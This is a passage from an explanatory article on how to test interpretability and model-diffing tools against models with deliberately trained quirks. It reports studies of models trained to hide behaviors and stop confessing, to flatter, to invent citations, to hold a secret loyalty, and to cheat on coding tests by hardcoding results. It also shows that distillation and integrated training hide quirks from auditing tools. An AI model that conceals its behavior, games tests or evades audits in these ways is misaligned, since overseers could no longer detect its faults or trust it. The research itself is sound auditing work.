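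One of the tested models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model started writing about coffee for cat lovers. The tests covered 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others played Taboo or had been trained on harmful advice, such as financial or medical advice.

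To measure how much the lens helps, Minder and colleagues gave its output to an AI agent that had to work out what the training was about. The agent could also send prompts to both models. Another language model scored its answer from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens output, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens output, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
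| No lens output, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, but the 91% is less impressive than it looks because, for the 20 models with false facts, the agent could score 2 by naming only the topic, such as cake baking. To score higher, it had to name some of the false facts.

### Why these traces weaken a passed test

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by leaning toward cakes at every token, whatever the text. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the activation of M′ with that of M, but only along the direction d of the average difference:

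h′ ← h′ + ((h − h′)·d)d

With d = (1, 0), h = (1, 4) and h′ = (3, 5), the new activation is (1, 5). This edit made all three tested models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions did about as much harm.

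Broader training left much weaker traces. Chat training, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, left few or none. In another test, the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with their versions from before chat training, so the difference included both kinds of training. The agent's scores hardly changed. The effects of narrow fine-tuning had masked those of chat training, even though chat training changed the model much more. A tool that finds a narrowly trained quirk may therefore still miss a behavior that arises in ordinary training.

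A tool may also be responding to how the tester made the edit, as with the marks that ROME leaves. Suppose a tester trains false facts about cakes into a model, and the tool's report changes to "cakes". The tool might give the same report for a model trained on accurate documents about cakes, which would mean it detected the topic of the documents and missed the false beliefs. The tester could check for this by training that second model as a sham edit.

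### Reading the difference in logits

A simpler tool needs only the logits that the two models give to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of token v under M′ − logit of token v under M

after each stretch of text x. Suppose training raises the logit of "cake" from −2 to 1 and that of "the" from 8 to 8.1. The model will still almost certainly write "the", so its output shows nothing, but "cake" has risen by 3 and "the" by only 0.1. With the recommended settings, the tool looks at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, lists the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and reports the tokens that appear on these lists most often.

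Kocher and colleagues compared logit differences with the activation difference lens on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on documents containing false claims about cakes. They mixed in up to twice as much web text, which makes the traces of fine-tuning harder to find. At every dilution, logit differences produced more relevant tokens and helped the agent give better answers. However, they tested only the logit-lens version of the activation difference lens, and Minder and colleagues had already found that the Patchscopes version worked better.

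The tool also did well on a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers had given this model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (reward models score a language model's answers during training) and then trained it to hide them. The model is a replica of the one used in a blind auditing game, described in a later section. Kocher and colleagues linked the reported tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, the tool listed "chocolate" at 12.5% of positions, and one of the beliefs is that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. The reported tokens also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, they included words for colors, which fit a belief about Spanish answers.

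An auditor who sees a token such as "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, can learn which topic to investigate but not what the model believes about it. Some tokens are also only loosely related to the beliefs they count toward, such as "math" and "population", and a random list of common words might match several of the 52 too.

Some of the output clearly comes from the training material rather than the quirk. Kocher and colleagues took a model with false beliefs about both cakes and code comments and grouped tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about cakes and another was about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments, which match the headings of the synthetic documents. Diluting the fine-tuning data with web text also often had the unintended effect of raising the logits of pornographic words.

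### Comparing answers

A tester can also ignore the internals and the logits and compare what the two models write. The method that Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested resembles the automated search by Pope and colleagues, but it groups differences instead of prompts. A language model notes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar notes, and a language model summarizes each group as a statement of the form "model A does this more". Kempf and colleagues ran it on 1,000 prompts from real users and checked each statement on 500 new ones, with two measures:

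- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behavior appears in one model's answer more than in the other's.
- Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the statement names the right model.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the method produced the statement that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This statement was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, so a tester with 20 prompts could easily have missed the behavior. The method also detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

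It failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, reporting instead that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and more often factually wrong. A rival method, which ran both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, also missed the assumption. The reported differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed its assumption in answers to these prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it, though a tool with access to the model's internals might have.

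Other diffing tools, called crosscoders, train a single sparse autoencoder on both models at once. A later section discusses their false discoveries.

### One quirk, seven ways to train it

All these tests leave open whether a tool would find the same quirk if researchers had trained it in another way. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models. They chose three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up. They trained each quirk into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. Six of the seven methods start from a finished model and train it on demonstrations, on synthetic documents or with DPO, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data.

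The seventh, *integrated DPO*, is meant to be more realistic. The developers of OLMo published its training data, so the researchers could go back and repeat its original preference training with quirk examples mixed in. These made up less than 2.5% of the data. There was no separate fine-tuning stage, and the quirk arrived along with everything else that this stage of training teaches. (Gemma's data isn't public, so for Gemma they added a round of OLMo's preference training and mixed the quirk into that.)

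A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They measured this with 435 prompts on relevant subjects, using a language model as judge. The false cake facts appeared in about 30% of answers, Italian favoritism in about 12% and submarines in about 75%. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also tested whether a language model that had not been told the quirk could work it out from the models' ordinary answers. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

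This is an unusually thorough manipulation check, and it makes the results hard to dismiss. The researchers tested activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. By default, each tool compared the model with an earlier checkpoint from before preference training. These are the logit lens readings at the last layer of OLMo for the submarine quirk. Each is the average total probability that the lens gave to words related to the quirk:

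| Training | Answers with the quirk | Reading with the earlier checkpoint | Reading without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 75% | 0.687 | 0.00001 |
| Demonstrations, diluted | 77% | 0.162 | below 0.00001 |
| DPO | 75% | 0.208 | below 0.00001 |
| DPO, diluted | 78% | 0.095 | below 0.00001 |
| Integrated DPO | 81% | 0.034 | below 0.00001 |

The integrated model mentioned submarines most often, but its lens reading was only a twentieth of the highest. Someone who had made only the first model would have concluded that the lens works very well, while someone who had made only the last would have been much less impressed.

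The order also varied by quirk. For Italian food, the logit lens gave the integrated model the highest reading and put both demonstration models near the bottom, although many readings for that quirk were too low to distinguish from noise. Activation oracles and steering were more consistent, and with each the integrated model came last or second to last for essentially every quirk on both base models. Investigators using the oracles' output identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all directly trained models.

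Without the earlier checkpoint, the logit lens found almost nothing at the last layer. The oracles also generally did worse, and for Italian food the large differences between training methods disappeared. This matters for real audits because auditors often have no earlier version of the model that is known to lack the behavior.

Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods left the clearest signs of the quirk. The submarine quirk was generally harder to find when the researchers regenerated its training data with a language model instead of adapting existing conversations, even though the models showed it about as often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only on the cake models, whose quirk the tools rarely found anyway.

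### Does diluting the training data hide a quirk?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of a model organism. In their experiments, adding one part web text to ten parts quirk documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal parts, the agent's average score was no longer above 2 in any setting. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal parts but found no such consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, dilution clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

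Part of the disagreement may come from how strongly the models learned the quirk. When Minder and colleagues added web text to a fixed number of quirk documents, the models learned the false facts less well, and the loss was considerable in the Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues instead trained until the diluted model showed the quirk as often as the undiluted one. One diluted cake model needed 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, while its undiluted counterpart needed 2,688. Extra training on the quirk could restore some of the traces that dilution removes.

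Strength can't be the whole explanation, because in the Qwen and Gemma models the traces faded even though the models retained the false facts much better. The two studies also diluted different kinds of training. Minder and colleagues added web text to synthetic documents, whereas Szablewski and colleagues mostly added chat data, about 36% of which was duplicates, to demonstrations and preference pairs. Kocher and colleagues could still detect the cake training in diluted models where the activation difference lens did poorly, so one tool may detect a trace that another misses.

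Distillation hid quirks more reliably than dilution. Szablewski and colleagues collected answers from a teacher model with a quirk and trained a clean student model from the other family on them, so that OLMo learned from Gemma and vice versa. They made 96 such students. When the teacher had been trained to have the quirk, activation oracles revealed it in 16.3% of attempts on the student, and the rate was 6.0% when that training was ordinary DPO. Their explanation is that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in a model trained on it. The student trains only on the teacher's ordinary answers.

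All of these models have about a billion parameters, and their quirks are benign. They are also matched only on how often they express the quirk. Two models that mention submarines equally often may differ in how prominently they do so, and a tool that gives them different readings might be detecting that difference. However, a twentyfold difference in readings at nearly the same rate of expression is hard to explain that way.

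### What helps an investigator?

AuditBench uses larger models and more worrying behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They installed each one with demonstrations and with synthetic documents. Then they trained the models to stop confessing, using either of two methods:

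- Supervised fine-tuning trains on conversations from which a language model has removed the confessions.
- KTO, which resembles DPO but doesn't need paired answers, also penalizes the original confessions.

That makes 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. None of the tools compared the model with the original Llama. These are some of the overall success rates:

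| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of contexts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the top three tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. None of the three reads activations.

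The five tools that read or change activations were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. They helped mainly on models trained on documents with only the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made hardly any difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on models with KTO training. On the hardest models, which combined demonstrations with KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

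The most successful tool, which has the model continue raw text, may owe much of its success to the training material. It worked in 86.6% of investigations of models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker concealment training. Those documents describe the model's behavior, so having the model write more raw text may reproduce the descriptions. The risk of detecting how a model was trained, rather than how it behaves, therefore also applies to tools that don't look inside the model.

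Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool surfaces relevant evidence but the agent still fails. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In other cases the tool misled the agent. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

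Tools sometimes greatly increased the agent's success rate. For example, one model was fine-tuned to express skepticism toward AI regulation only when the user brings up specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles.

Because of this gap, an investigation's success is a poor measure of whether the tool's report is right. The report on the cheating model pointed to the right subject, but the investigation counts as a failure. An agent could also succeed with a worthless report, by chatting with the model or because one of its ten guesses happened to be right. Running the same agent on the original Llama would show how often it names a behavior, such as flattery, that nobody trained into the model. It is better to also score the report directly, as Sheshadri and colleagues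 did in separate evaluations while developing their tools.

### Varying the edit

A tester who wants to know whether a tool detects a behavior, rather than the training that installed it, has to vary the two separately. Take the submarine quirk and three models. The table lists what two imaginary tools would report about them:

| Model | Tool that detects the habit | Tool that detects traces of documents |
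|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents that describe the habit | Mentions submarines | Mentions submarines |
| Given the same habit by integrated DPO | Mentions submarines | No change |
| Trained on ordinary documents about submarines, without the habit | No change | Mentions submarines |

Both tools pass when tested on the first model alone. The second model adds an invariance relation, which requires a tool to report a behavior the same way however the tester installed it. The third model receives a sham edit, which has the same subject and format as the real edit but leaves out the behavior. The tester should confirm that the behavior is absent by measuring how often the third model brings up submarines in military conversations, since training on ordinary documents could create the habit by accident.

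The invariance relation needs some tolerance, because two training methods never produce exactly the same behavior. Matching how often the models show the quirk, as Szablewski and colleagues did, removes the most obvious difference. They also recommend using several training methods and base models, including distilled models as hard cases that are easy to produce, and not treating the result on any single model as meaningful. Results should also appear separately for each method. If a tool finds a quirk in 90% of attempts on models trained on documents and 10% on integrated ones, the 50% average is far from its success rate on either type.

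Nobody knows which of these methods best matches how unwanted behaviors arise in the most advanced models. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect, because later training has more chance to blend them with everything else the model learns. They changed only the preference stage when training their integrated models, so that prediction remains untested.

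## How can the effect of an edit be told apart from the tool's own noise?

Suppose a tester asks an activation oracle ten times what is unusual about a model, and 3 of the 10 answers mention flattery. The tester fine-tunes the model to flatter users and asks again, and now 7 of the 10 answers mention it. The rise looks large, but Fisher's exact test gives it a two-sided p-value of only about 0.18:

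2 × (1² + 10² + 45² + 120²) / 184,756 ≈ 0.18

There are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 answers mention flattery. The squares count the ways in which 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the mentions come before the edit, and doubling their sum includes the ways in which 7, 8, 9 or 10 do. So if the edit had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur 18% of the time.

With 20 answers for each model and the same proportions (6 and 14), the p-value drops to about 0.026. That would be decent evidence that the oracle describes these two models differently. But the difference might have nothing to do with flattery, because any fine-tuning could have changed the oracle's answers.

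### Where the variation comes from

A report can vary for at least five reasons, and more sampling helps with only some of them:

| Source of variation | How to average it out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the tool's text | Ask the tool more often | Answers that the tool tends to give about any model |
| Choice of prompts | Use more prompts, the same ones before and after | Anything peculiar to the style of those prompts |
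| The judge that scores the reports | Score each report several times | A consistent bias, such as counting all politeness as flattery |
| The tool's training seed | Train the tool again | Flaws in the training method |
| The seed of the edit | Make the edit again on a fresh copy of the model | Flaws in the editing method |

A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If a tester makes m copies of the edited model and collects n answers about each, the standard error of the average score is

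√(σ_edit² / m + σ_answer² / (m·n))

where σ_edit is the standard deviation between copies and σ_answer the standard deviation between answers about one copy. Say these are 3 and 10 points. A hundred answers about a single copy give a standard error of 3.2 points, and ten thousand answers reduce it only to 3.0. Ten copies with ten answers each give 1.4, from the same hundred answers.

How large σ_edit usually is remains unclear, since the reshuffling check by Szablewski and colleagues covered only one quirk.

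The tool's seed matters less if the tester trains the tool once and keeps it frozen, since both reports then come from the same tool. The result then holds for that copy, and another might do worse.

Software can also change a report. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tried a different implementation of attention on Qwen3.6-27B. The model still wrote the same text, but its activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to 0.97 with the usual ones. A tester who updated the software between two runs could therefore get a different report on an unedited model, and averaging would not reveal why.

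### How much do sparse autoencoders depend on the seed?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Some of the unmatched features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

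A tester can't isolate the effect of an edit by training one SAE on the original model and another on the edited model, then listing the features of the second that have no partner in the first. On Llama 3 8B, about 70% of the features would be on that list even if nobody had edited the model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature of a given SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it leveled off. An older type of SAE, which penalizes large activations instead of fixing how many features may be active, had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the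 activations, compared with 89% for the main type.

The unstable features mattered little individually, since deleting them hardly affected the SAE's reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Many also seem to describe the same thing in different ways. If one SAE uses the three axes of a three-dimensional space, another might use a rotated set that includes the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its cosine similarity with each axis is only 0.58, so it counts as a new feature although both sets cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs did cover much the same subspace, although they don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

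A tester can therefore trust a shift more if it involves features that recur across seeds. The researchers also built new SAEs from the most stable features of several runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

Feature stability distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score highly.

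### How much do circuits vary?

Circuit-discovery tools report which connections between components a model relies on for a task. The usual method scores every connection on many example prompts, averages the scores and keeps the highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result depends on the examples. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and ran the tool on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

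J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would score about 0.56 if they shared 72 of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should average at least 0.8 to be called stable. Settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, a different way of averaging and a different way of replacing activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

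Some of this variation comes from the model. Even when the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, it typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With the fast approximations that most tools use, the variation was larger than the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise that comes from approximation with a method called CEAP. The standard tool, EAP-IG, moves the input from one prompt to another in small steps and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. CEAP instead multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in a step where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in a step where it is 5. EAP-IG gives a score of 3 × 1.0 = 3, while CEAP gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Across fresh samples of prompts, the circuits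 CEAP found overlapped with one another at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

Better arithmetic doesn't help if the model itself handles two phrasings differently. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase this task, and they compared circuits for whole datasets rather than single prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also notes that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially, and aims to guarantee that the circuit stays the same when only a limited number of examples change.

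Until such guarantees are common, a tester should run the tool on identical prompts before and after the edit and report the results for each template separately, because an average over templates could hide a real change in one of them.

### Ranking the real edit among sham edits

Estimating every source of variation separately would take a long time. Sham edits allow the tester to measure their combined effect. A good sham goes through the same procedure as the real edit and differs only in the thing under test:

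- For steering or removing a direction, the tester uses random directions of the same length at the same layer.
- For fine-tuning, the tester trains on neutral data with the same format, number of examples and learning rate.
- For a fact edit, the tester uses the same method at the same layer to rewrite an unrelated fact.

Suppose the tester makes 19 sham edits, each with its own seed, and measures how far the tool's flattery score rises after each. If the tool doesn't respond to anything special about the real edit, then the real edit is just one of 20 similar edits, and each has the same chance of producing the largest rise. Statisticians call such edits exchangeable. The p-value is

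p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of shams and b is how many of them raised the score at least as much as the real edit did. If the real edit beats all 19, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With only 4 shams, it can't fall below 0.2. The test is one-sided, so the tester has to state beforehand that the score should rise.

Running the tool 19 times on one sham model measures the same sham 19 times and leaves out the variation between edits. Fine-tuning 19 neutral models is expensive, but the tester can reuse them as shams for edits that instill flattery, false facts about cakes or a fondness for submarines, provided that the training setup is the same.

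Exchangeability often fails because the shams are too mild. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any particular direction, so adding it may hardly affect the model's behavior. The tool's output could then shift most for the real edit only because that edit damaged the model most. A tester can draw many random directions and keep those that change the model's predictions about as much as the real edit does, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads.

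The choice of sham also determines what a low p-value means. If the real edit trains the model on false documents about cakes and the 19 shams train it on neutral text, a low p-value may show only that the tool detects the topic. Training on accurate documents about cakes would therefore make a better sham.

### Subtracting what changes everywhere

Fine-tuning might raise a tool's flattery score on every text, including texts where the model has nobody to flatter. A difference-in-differences score subtracts this general rise:

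D = (change on target items) − (change on control items)

Suppose the score rises from 0.20 to 0.55 on poetry conversations and from 0.10 to 0.30 on long division. The difference between the two rises is D = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. The score shouldn't have risen on long division, but it rose more than half as much there as on poetry. The tester can also calculate D for each of the 19 sham edits and rank the real edit against them by D instead of by the raw rise.

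The subtraction assumes that any general effect of the training is equally large on both sets of items. This assumption fails near the ends of a scale. On a scale that ends at 1, for example, a score of 0.95 can't rise by 0.20. The subtraction also misleads if the edit spreads beyond the items it targets. A model trained to flatter poets may start praising people's arithmetic too. A correct tool would then give higher readings on the arithmetic items, and D would understate how well the tool works. The manipulation check should reveal this, because the praise will appear in the model's answers.

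### Testing thousands of features at once

A tool that reports many features will also flag some by chance. If a tester checks 16,384 SAE features and accepts p-values up to 0.05, about 819 features will pass even when nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of features, which gives a threshold of about 0.000003. To reach that threshold by ranking the real edit against sham edits, the tester would need more than 327,000 sham edits.

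Comparing maximums requires far fewer shams. The tester puts all the features on a common scale and records only the largest shift from each sham. If 19 shams give maximums between 2.8 and 3.9 standard deviations, any feature that the real edit shifts by more than 3.9 has a corrected p-value of 1/20. This works because each sham had the same 16,384 chances as the real edit to produce a large shift by accident.

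Testers who can tolerate a few errors may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values of m features, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/m, and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. For five features with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, it accepts three, while a threshold of 0.05 divided by five accepts only one. A tester who chooses a single feature to test before the edit needs no correction.

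### Why crosscoders mark old features as new

These precautions matter especially for crosscoders, the sparse autoencoders that researchers train on two models at once. A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, introduced them. On each text, feature j has a single activation f_j but two decoder directions, one for each model:

base reconstruction = Σ f_j d_j(base), chat reconstruction = Σ f_j d_j(chat)

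If a feature's base direction has length zero, the feature contributes only to the chat model. Researchers interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts the model had learned in chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two reasons to doubt this. Both come from a term in the training objective, called the L1 penalty, that keeps features sparse:

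f_j · (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

The penalty can push the weaker direction all the way to zero, which they call complete shrinkage. Take a text with f_j = 1 on which a feature should have length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, training minimizes

(true length − learned length)² + λ · (learned length)

The best learned length is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the learned lengths are 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The crosscoder therefore marks the feature as chat-only, although the base model has it at nearly a third of its strength in the chat model.

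The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. If both features are active on the same texts with the same strength, their penalty equals that of a single shared feature, so training doesn't favor the shared feature, even though it describes the models accurately.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly a supposedly chat-only feature shows up in the base model's activations. They multiplied the feature's contribution by a number β, chose the β that best fitted the base activations, and divided it by the best β for the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this check.

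They also trained a crosscoder without the penalty, called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across each batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed. A second test gave similar evidence. The researchers ranked features by the difference in length between their two directions, added the top or bottom half to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. In the BatchTopK version, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions at the start of a response, and the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 version, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

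Even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a concept or changed which texts activate an existing one. In a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers also reported that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings. This is probably because they compete for limited space with shared features, which help to reconstruct both models. The researchers propose designating a few features as shared and giving them a weaker sparsity penalty.

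Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and divided the dictionary into three fixed parts, one for each model and one shared by both. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version found more of the exclusive concepts than the others. It usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive part or features that matched no concept. They argue that a safety audit should accept this trade because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

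But the division means that a feature's length can't be used as evidence of exclusivity. The design gives every feature in an exclusive part length zero in the other model, even if the two models are identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate a feature, and having a language model judge whether steering with the feature had the same effect on both models.

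### Delta-Crosscoder and its null test

The effects of narrow fine-tuning are hard for a crosscoder to detect because a small change adds little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. Only non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can contribute to this prediction. The training data includes both models' answers to general prompts to bring out differences between them.

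The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs, a Taboo model and models trained on harmful advice. For each, they took the three non-shared features weighted most toward the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. In each organism, they found at least one feature connected to the trained behavior. A crosscoder with designated shared features yielded such a feature for six organisms. For one of the BatchTopK versions, the paper gives two different counts, four and five.

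Kassem and colleagues describe these results as false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the others. They count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature for an organism, which most people would call a false negative. A false positive in the usual sense is a feature that the method flags although it has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The results on that are less impressive, because in most organisms only steering with the top-ranked feature had a systematic effect on the behavior. The other flagged features could still reflect real changes that are irrelevant to the behavior, so they don't provide a true false-positive rate either.

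The null test checks for false positives more directly. Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each feature by the relative lengths of its two directions, where 0.5 means equal. All the non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect when used for steering. This shows that the method doesn't produce large false differences between identical models.

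This test is easy to pass, however, because two identical models have exactly the same activations on the same text, which leaves no difference for the method to pick up. A model fine-tuned on neutral data would differ from the original in many small ways, and the test doesn't show how many of these Delta-Crosscoder would flag. The margin may also be thin, since the paper gives the highest score for one real edit as "52.5", presumably meaning 0.525, which is not far above 0.506. Even if the identical copies counted as a sham edit, a ranking with one sham can't give a p-value below 1/2.

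A stronger test would be to train 20 Delta-Crosscoders with different seeds, each comparing the original model with a different version of it, and then rank the highest score from each run. One version would have the real edit and the other 19 would have sham fine-tuning. The ranking would account for the crosscoder's seed, the edit's seed and the number of features. All 20 runs should use the same text. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, which could help a topic such as cakes appear among its features. They got similar results without that data, but checked only two kinds of organism.

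### Can agreement between answers serve as a probability?

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's confidence matches how often it is right. They used four oracles and, for each, 20 copies of its subject model that hid different secret words. With 100 prompts and three ways of asking for the word, they asked each oracle 6,000 questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the oracle's confidence, so the same answer in 14 of 20 samples counted as 70% confidence.

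They measured the mismatch by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. If the oracle is right 60% of the time in a group where its average confidence is 80%, the gap is 0.2. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. It depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampled answers are:

| Subject model | Correct at temperature 1.0 | Error at 0.3 | Error at 1.0 | Lowest error (temperature) |
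|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 (1.0) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.08 (2.0) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.04 (1.75) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.12 (1.3) |

At low temperatures, an oracle repeats itself whether or not it is right. Agreement among its answers can therefore approximate the probability that an answer is right only at a suitable temperature, which differs between oracles. Torrielli and colleagues could find a good temperature using just five secret words they already knew, by choosing the one at which average agreement matched accuracy. They recommend a temperature of 1.0 when an auditor is looking for an unknown behavior and has no such examples.

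The confidence numbers that the oracles stated were useless. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Giving the oracle the 20 possible words and comparing their probabilities raised accuracy on Gemma 2 9B from 22% to 59%, and the resulting confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than any other method. The accuracy gain came largely from cases where the oracle had written something generic, such as "secret" or "password".

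An oracle's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated for a before-and-after test. If the tester keeps the temperature fixed, an oracle that is always overconfident will be overconfident about both the real edit and the shams. But its answers must have room to change. Some of the oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained answered "No" by default, and such an oracle could answer "No" 20 out of 20 times both before and after an edit, even if the edit had shifted its probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly would reveal the shift.

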